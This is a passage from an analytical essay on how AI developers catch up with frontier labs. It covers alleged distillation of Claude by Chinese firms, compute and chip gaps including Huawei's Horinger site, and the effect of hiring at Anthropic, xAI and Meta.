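| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Coding |

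Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and says that other companies saw some of the same activity. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with all four and supports the American restrictions on selling chips to China. Still, some details of its account are quite specific. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

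The four campaigns differ greatly in size. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were as long as MiniMax's on average, they totalled a little over a billion tokens. That much data could improve a particular skill but could hardly account for a whole frontier model.

DeepSeek may have got more from those exchanges than one would expect from the number of tokens, because it used Claude as a grader as well as a teacher. A program can't grade an essay the way it can check a sum, and Guo and colleagues name the lack of reliable rewards for writing as a weakness of their method. With Claude as the grader, a rival can do its own reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer. The rival is in effect using the judgement that Anthropic built into Claude, which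 is a form of black-boxing.

In a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The six were the four companies Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and said that DeepSeek had used it to train R1 and V3.

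The agencies' published evidence does not explain the original R1. Most of the models they list as DeepSeek's sources, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list omits o1, the model that R1 matched. It includes GPT-4o, but that model solved only 9 per cent of the AIME problems, while DeepSeek's own V3 solved 39 per cent, so DeepSeek had little to learn from GPT-4o about contest mathematics. The agencies may have evidence that they did not publish.

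DeepSeek's own account doesn't rule out some indirect copying. Guo and colleagues say that they trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add another model's outputs, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test reinforcement learning without any text from o1, they used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. After the training it scored 22 per cent on AIME, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary version. This shows that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without o1's outputs, but not how much the text on those web pages helped the far larger V3-Base.

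### How much of the catching up was copying?

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless the day after the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry argued distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that have based products on Chinese open models, though the makers of those models had chosen to release them.

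Reuters found wider use of distillation when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published in November. Chinese companies had written software to automate distillation, and the government was encouraging it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. A former Alibaba engineer said the technique appeals to developers who are short of chips because they can pay once for a good answer to a hard question and reuse it repeatedly in training.

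Reuters also reported disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to the American official, who had knowledge of talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators there defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

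The evidence on R1 supports the two people close to the developers, at least for that model. DeepSeek had an efficient base model and published an algorithm that trained it to reason, using checkable answers. The American official could be right about the models of 2026, since the reported campaigns were far larger. Nobody outside the companies can settle the question, because that would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the American outputs and one without.

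American companies can make distillation harder, but doing so has drawbacks for them. The agencies advised them to watch for suspicious accounts and alter the answers those accounts receive, which could also make answers worse for honest customers. Epoch AI points out that a company could instead reserve its strongest models for itself or selected customers. Rivals would then have little to copy. They would still know that the capability was possible, but would have to find the method themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

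## Developers with less compute, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance within four months, but it had nearly finished training a strong base model when OpenAI announced o1. Other developers may know that a capability is possible and employ people who could build it, but still lack the chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If compute is a separate barrier, developers with much less of it should stay behind no matter how good their engineers are.

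### What 809 models show about compute

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of know-how. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They fitted this equation:

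ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the share of questions the model gets right, after a correction for guessing. The left side, the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50 per cent and 1.39 for a score of 80 per cent. Using log-odds keeps the equation from predicting scores above 100 per cent. *C* is the training compute, calculated with the 6 × *N* × *D* rule. The period term is the advantage common to all models from the same months, so it measures progress that developers share. The developer term is a company's average advantage over small developers that use the same compute in the same period. The remainder is everything else about a particular model.

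Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. A model that scores 80 per cent would therefore have scored about 65 per cent with a tenth of the compute, if nothing else had changed.

The other terms can also be converted into compute. Models from July 2024 onwards have an advantage of 0.692 over those from the first year, and the compute coefficient is 0.789 before rounding. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is about 7.5. Shared progress therefore let developers reach the same score with about 7.5 times less compute. The same calculation gives each company's efficiency compared with small developers.

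| Developer | Times as efficient as small developers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 61 |
| 01.AI | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 |
| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2 |

At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The extra compute predicts a gain of 2.9, shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3. The residual is −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did much worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

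Know-how mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell fifty-fold over the period. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

These results support the view that a rival without chips can't lead, but several of the numbers are doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the study uses an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that estimate is much too high, the equation will assign too large a gain to compute and offset the excess with a negative remainder, which is the pattern in the results. When the researchers dropped the website's estimates, compute was still the largest factor, but the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and its compute figure also appears to be wrong. The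 study puts it at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which seems to count all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active for each token. The real figure is about eighteen times smaller. With that correction and the study's own coefficient of 0.79, extra compute accounts for about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B, instead of about four-fifths. The same error probably explains part of DeepSeek's place at the bottom of the table.

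The 61-fold advantage is also hard to interpret. It compares Nvidia with small developers, and the widest gap between two of the named companies is about 27-fold. The advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A developer's advantage also reflects secret recipes, better data and help from stronger models, as well as its engineers' tacit knowledge. Nvidia made its most efficient model in the study, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The study's compute figure for Minitron apparently leaves out the compute Nvidia used for the larger model.

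The gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer also depends on the test. It was 41-fold on MMLU-Pro and 186-fold on a mathematics test. The study leaves out reasoning models, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering, and its data end two months after R1's release. It therefore can't show how far behind a developer short of compute will be in late 2026.

### Can copying make up for a tenfold gap?

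Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a developer with less compute can catch up only if it has some advantage that helps it more than it helps the leader. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

A developer with less compute might invent better methods. A shortage of chips gives its researchers a reason to look for ways to use less compute, and a small developer loses less when a risky training run fails. But testing a new method takes compute, and AI companies use most of their compute on experiments. Some methods also help more at larger scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore thinks the richer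 companies are more likely to find new methods first.

The developer with less compute could instead copy the leader's methods, knowing from the demonstration that the work will pay off. Epoch AI accepts that this happens but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a rival that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader can also copy the follower, especially when the follower publishes its model.

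MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them trial and error. This is some evidence for the sceptic, since a rival that had learned everything it needed from a demonstration would have little left to test. But outsiders don't know how many of those experiments repeat the leaders' work and how many test new ideas.

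Distillation is the one method that clearly favours followers. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute they need several-fold, which would close only part of a tenfold gap. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it calls its evidence limited and says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could prove it wrong.

### How far behind the followers are

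The followers are nevertheless close behind. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

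Even that figure overstates the time Moonshot took, because the count keeps rising until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November. Moonshot had already begun selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on this index in about 52 days.

Other measurements give longer delays, especially for cybersecurity. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the first part of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). It did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched one from seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar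 result in October for its successor, GLM-5.3.

| What the tests covered | Published | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | July 2026 | 7 |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| General index, best model | December 2026 | 3 |

These comparisons are between open-weight and closed models, so they only roughly compare developers with little compute to developers with a lot. Moonshot and Z.ai have little compute, but Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and can hardly have lacked chips. Its open-weight model Ergo was still 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Amazon may have chosen to spend little on training Ergo, but a shortage of compute still wouldn't explain the delay.

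Followers that lag by six months also have capabilities that matter. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used published patches to work out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per version.

### How a gap in compute becomes a delay

Falling costs can explain how a developer stays close to the frontier without reaching it. Each dollar of compute produces a better model every year because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this improvement. More developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and developers already at that level can build something better for the same money (the performance effect).

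Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to reach today and the price falls tenfold every two years. A leading company spends $1 billion on each new model, a follower spends $100 million and a university group spends $10 million.

| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the capability | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| Who can afford it | Leader | Leader and follower | All three |
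| What the leader's $1 billion buys, at today's prices | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

In two years the follower will have what the leader has today, but by then the leader will have a new model that would cost $10 billion at today's prices. The follower eventually reaches every level the leader does, but always two years later. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" for much the same reason.

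Real leaders also raise their spending, so one has to ask how fast their effective compute grows, meaning their compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If it grows *g*-fold a year, and the follower has 1/*k* of the leader's and grows at the same rate, then:

delay in years = log(*k*) / log(*g*)

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, and that the compute a language model needs halved every 10 to 25 months because of better methods. Together these give a *g* of about 5.6 to 9.2. A follower with a tenth of the compute would then be 12 to 16 months behind. If it made its training four times as efficient by learning from the leader's outputs, *k* would fall from 10 to 2.5 and the delay would fall to five or six months.

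The growth rates are old, and the fourfold saving is a guess consistent with Epoch AI's "several-fold". Even so, the result is close to the measured lags. Even if copying doesn't close a tenfold gap, as Epoch AI says, the follower can be only months behind, because a few months ago the leader had no more effective compute than the follower has now.

The calculation assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap has probably not changed much, which would explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. But it has good data only on training compute, where the gap has widened somewhat. If American companies' new data centres widen it further, followers will fall further behind even if they copy as well as before.

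Performance ceilings have the opposite effect. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. Similarly, when the best models are close to full marks on an AI test, a follower's score can catch up with the leader's even if the leader's model is still much better at work the test does not cover.

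### Why the measured lag may be too short

Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, which would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. If tuning explains the whole difference, the public tests understate the delay by about four months. But the two groups of tests cover different abilities, and open models may be weaker at those in the private group.

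Leading companies may also have better models that they have not released. Raschka's method counts from the day the public could use a closed model, so it measures how far followers are behind released models. This is a reasonable way to time the demonstration effect, because a demonstration can only begin to help a rival once the leader shows its results, but it is a poor way to measure the leader's whole advantage.

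Moonshot was also fast partly because it built Kimi K3.1 Pro from an existing model. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the company gave further training to Kimi K3, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had released in July. Such training is usually much cheaper than building a base model, as it was for R1, so Moonshot's next base model will be a harder test of its speed.

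Some people think Chinese models are close to American ones mainly because of distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, objects that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is weak evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences work.

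The shortage of compute is clearer when a developer tries to serve its users. Moonshot trained a competitive model, Kimi K3, but stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling it on 17 July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that releasing the model's parameters helps with this problem, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

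### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Chinese developers are short of compute mainly because American export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. About 72 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers have shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China has plenty of data-centre space for more chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, which gives China more than two-fifths of the American capacity but about a seventh of the AI compute.

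Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and used the heat these could remove to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to their computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. By November 2026 the site probably had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation.

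The Huawei Horinger data centre in China has as much compute as about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, though the figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

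Huawei's output is only part of the compute available to Chinese developers. They also own Nvidia chips that they bought legally, and they can rent more in other countries. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

Huawei can't yet fill the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (September 2026), Somala and Bye estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. They expected it to make roughly a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 on paper. CFR, an American think tank, had earlier also estimated 4 per cent for 2026, under assumptions that favoured Huawei, and expected 2 per cent for 2027.

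### Training on Huawei's chips

A developer that gets enough Huawei chips still has to make them work together. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on them, and Huawei sent engineers to help. They could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

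In Collins's study of lasers, a lab that couldn't get its laser to work usually succeeded after a visit from someone who had built one. DeepSeek had Huawei staff on site when it tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but it still failed. The most likely reason is that nobody, including Huawei, yet knew how to run that kind of training job reliably on those chips, so the staff had no skill to pass on.

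Much of the difficulty is in the software. CUDA, which programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, improved over many years as AI companies found faults and Nvidia fixed them. Epoch AI describes the Chinese equivalents as full of bugs, unstable and poorly documented. Good documentation would make some of the missing knowledge explicit, so that any developer could use it. But finding the faults takes practice on large training runs, and a developer under pressure to release a model has a good reason to do those runs on Nvidia's chips.

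Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* noted in October 2025 that Chinese developers were starting to train some models on domestic chips and were already using these chips to run strong open-weight models. A year later, Epoch AI found that Chinese developers were using domestic chips more but still chose Nvidia's for training when they could get them. So far, then, Chinese chips have added more to developers' capacity to serve users than to their ability to train frontier models.

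### Learning to make the chips

Chip-making supports the sceptic's case better than language models do. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has shown what is possible, and SMIC, its closest Chinese counterpart, has known it for years. Yet SMIC's best mass-production process still fits only 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

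This is not a clean test of tacit knowledge, because SMIC can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce such machines until after 2030. Designing one takes a great deal of know-how, but a Chinese factory that could buy the machines would need much less.

Skill matters more directly in reducing defects. The chance that a piece of silicon has no defects falls exponentially with its area. If a factory leaves one random defect in every 4 square centimetres on average, a piece of that size has no defects 37 per cent of the time, and a piece of 6.65 square centimetres only 19 per cent of the time. Huawei recently cut the main pieces of silicon in its chips from about 6.65 to 4 square centimetres, probably because SMIC's defect rate made the larger ones too wasteful. The smaller pieces are easier to make but have less room for circuits.

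Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking and connecting thin memory chips. China's version is about two generations behind. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will probably make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest depend on slower memory, smuggled parts, or stock that Chinese companies built up before American controls took effect in December 2024. That stock will probably run out this year.

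Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as those suppliers build more capacity and learn to waste less of their output. But it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia's chips will keep improving too.

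## Know-how that moves with people: Anthropic, xAI and Meta

A developer needs more than chips to reach the frontier. Meta had more chips than almost any rival in 2025, but its new models disappointed users, and it responded by hiring researchers from its competitors. If much of the skill of training models is tacit, hiring people who have done the work should bring in knowledge that isn't in published papers. Anthropic and xAI are two more tests of this, since both started with experienced staff.

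### Anthropic's first year

A group of OpenAI staff left in early 2021 to start Anthropic. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, its last author. Two other founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led the research on how language models improve with scale, which had given OpenAI reason to expect GPT-3 to work.

Anthropic has not said when it first matched GPT-3. One outsider later guessed that it did so internally after about six months, in mid-2021. The earliest public evidence is an Anthropic paper from December 2021 that describes models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained on about 400 billion tokens. Training the largest took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, two-fifths of GPT-3's compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for that model and 2.00 for GPT-3.

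The two companies used different text, so nearly equal predicted losses don't prove equal ability. Stanford's HELM comparison later ranked a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model above the original GPT-3, but by then Anthropic had trained it further on people's judgements of its answers. Still, Anthropic probably had a model roughly as good as GPT-3 within a year of its founding.

That is fast for a new company, but AI21 Labs, whose founders had not worked at OpenAI, also took about a year from the GPT-3 paper. The veterans' advantage may lie in how little compute they used. AI21 built a model slightly larger than GPT-3, while Anthropic came close to the same predicted loss with a much smaller one, months before DeepMind published the formula used for that prediction. But Anthropic may have chosen the smaller size simply because it had fewer chips.

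Anthropic's founders brought more than tacit knowledge. They presumably remembered recipes that OpenAI had not published, just as Britain's Los Alamos veterans remembered enough to write a manual. Unlike Google, they were already convinced that larger models would be worth the cost. Investors also gave Anthropic $124 million in May 2021, over three times what AI21 had reportedly raised.

### xAI's two years to the frontier

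Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with eleven colleagues, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. By November the company had a model, Grok-1, that scored 73 per cent on the MMLU exam. That was slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but well below the 86 per cent of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

xAI then bought compute faster than anyone expected. In July 2024 it began training on Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100 chips, which it said it had built in 122 days. Grok 3 came out of Colossus in February 2025 and went straight to the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's choices between two anonymous answers. In July 2025 Grok 4 also led the index of many tests published by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. So xAI needed 19 to 24 months from its announcement to reach the frontier, depending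 on which ranking one trusts.

xAI has stayed near the frontier since then but hasn't kept the lead. In July 2026 Grok 4.5 scored 54, three points below third place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By then xAI was part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

It is hard to say how much of this speed came from the recruits. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. If so, xAI used its chips to make up for weaker methods. The MIT study of 809 models can't settle this, because its estimate of xAI's efficiency was too uncertain. Building a huge data centre in four months also takes know-how, though of a kind that has little to do with designing models.

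### Meta before and after its hiring

Meta's case is closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that by the end of 2024 it would have as much compute as nearly 600,000 H100s, though it needed much of that compute for advertising and for choosing what its users see. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout. They scored 18 and 13 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

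According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to standard tests. A Meta executive denied this at the time, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026).

Meta had put little of its compute into these models. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, Maverick's 17 billion active parameters and roughly 22 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is two-thirds of what DeepSeek used for V3 and about a seventeenth of what Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model. Maverick also learned from the outputs of Behemoth, a much bigger model that Meta announced but did not release. Llama 4 therefore shows that owning chips isn't enough, but we can't tell from it what Meta's old team could have done with all of the company's chips.

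In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta has spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the unit. Seven of the first eleven recruits Zuckerberg announced to his staff came from OpenAI. Another, Jack Rae, had led the work on Gopher at DeepMind. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was competing for the same people, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta has not published what it paid.

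The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The table shows how Artificial Analysis scored the unit's main releases. Artificial Analysis revised its index several times during the year and had lowered Muse Spark's score to 43 by August, so only the rankings can be compared across rows.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | 52 | Fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
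| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 7 points behind the leader |
| Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | September | 62 | 4 points behind the leader |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | 2 points behind the leader |
| Muse Wonder, scored in November | October | 44 | At least 15 points behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |

The August figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). In September only two Claude models scored higher than Meta's best, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier. The October score comes from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

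New tests partly explain the fall in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index on 27 October with a harder version, 60 per cent of which relies on private questions or withheld answers. Muse Wonder Full, which only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use, led one of the nine tests. But the top five models overall came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the sixth scored 50, so Muse Wonder Full was at least 8 points behind the leader, which scored 58. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). By 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed models from three rivals at 59 or above.

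Meta may have tuned its models for the older public tests, or the harder questions may simply separate models that had similar scores before. Either way, about sixteen months after the hiring began, Meta had gone from far behind the leaders to just behind them on one index, but was much further behind on the next.

### What else changed at Meta

The new staff achieved less than the rise from 18 to 52 suggests, because Muse Spark reasoned at length before answering and Llama 4 did not. DeepSeek had published a working method for training reasoning models in January 2025, which was also available to Meta's old team.

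Meta's efficiency claim is better evidence that the recruits knew something useful. The Decoder reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its training software and changed the model's design, optimisation and data selection. Meta claimed a more than tenfold saving in compute compared with Llama 4 Maverick, according to VentureBeat. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates implying that better methods reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.3 a year, so general progress would explain only a small part of a tenfold saving in one year. But the tenfold figure is Meta's own, and part of it may come from the switch to reasoning.

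The later models were also trained with more compute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the company trained the series at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the Muse Spark trend predicted and attributes this to larger and stronger base models, so at least part of the gain came from compute.

The table sets out what each company kept and what it changed.

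| Company | Roughly constant | Changed at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core researchers, with their experience and their confidence in scaling | Managers, code, chips, funding |
| xAI | Nothing, since there was no earlier xAI | Not applicable |
| Meta | Parent company, its wealth and its users' data | Researchers, managers, training software, data centres, use of reasoning |

To isolate the effect of skill, Meta would have had to give its new researchers the old chips and managers, or give its old researchers Prometheus. Even that would not separate tacit knowledge from secrets. A recruit who remembers which data filter worked at OpenAI brings explicit but unpublished knowledge, and once Meta's code includes it, outsiders can't distinguish its effect from that of skill.

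Anthropic, xAI and Meta are also famous companies that did well in the end. Inflection, which two former DeepMind researchers helped found in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and built good models, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024.

### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek is the main evidence that a developer can manage without veterans of the leading laboratories. It started in 2023, the same year as xAI. Its R1 model came out a month before Grok 3 and ranked only a few places lower on Chatbot Arena. Yet DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 2,048 chips, about a fiftieth of the number in the first version of xAI's Colossus.

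DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart checked the backgrounds of more than 200 people who wrote the company's five main papers up to February 2025. More than half had never left China to study or work. Only 24 per cent had any tie to the United States, and 63 per cent of those had spent just one year there.

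An American affiliation can mean a year at a university, so the share who had worked on large models at OpenAI or Google in the United States must be well under a quarter. But counting American affiliations leaves out contact with American companies inside China. Daya Guo, the first author of the R1 paper, did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

The minority with American experience may also have mattered out of proportion to their numbers, since it takes only a few people to pass on a method, as the laser builders found. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, an update by Johnston and Zegart, found that the 80 researchers with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Thirteen people had spent five years or more in the United States.

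Johnston and Zegart dispute the claim that DeepSeek succeeded with beginners. The 31 people who contributed to all five DeepSeek papers averaged more than 1,500 citations. But citations are a poor measure of what they knew before that work, because a famous paper raises its authors' counts. The group's median citation count rose from about 700 to 1,200 between the two studies, which Johnston and Zegart attribute partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's work.

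The same 31 people worked on every paper, which is better evidence of their experience. They had practised together for over a year before R1, and DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had been running large clusters of AI chips for even longer. Like the Chinese bomb designers, they seem to have acquired most of their skill by doing the work. So tacit knowledge may well have been necessary for R1, but DeepSeek did not have to get it by hiring people from OpenAI.

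Hiring can also favour the leader. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from rich laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but that they also move the other way. A leading company can pay its rivals' best people to join it, and they bring what they have learned.

### What xAI said its staff took with them

Companies sometimes sue over what they think a departing employee has taken. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get trade secrets. The complaint named the source code for Grok, which someone could copy in minutes, and xAI's advantage in setting up data centres quickly. xAI had already sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had intended to join OpenAI.

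Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI also had not alleged that the former employees used any stolen secrets in their new jobs, Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports.

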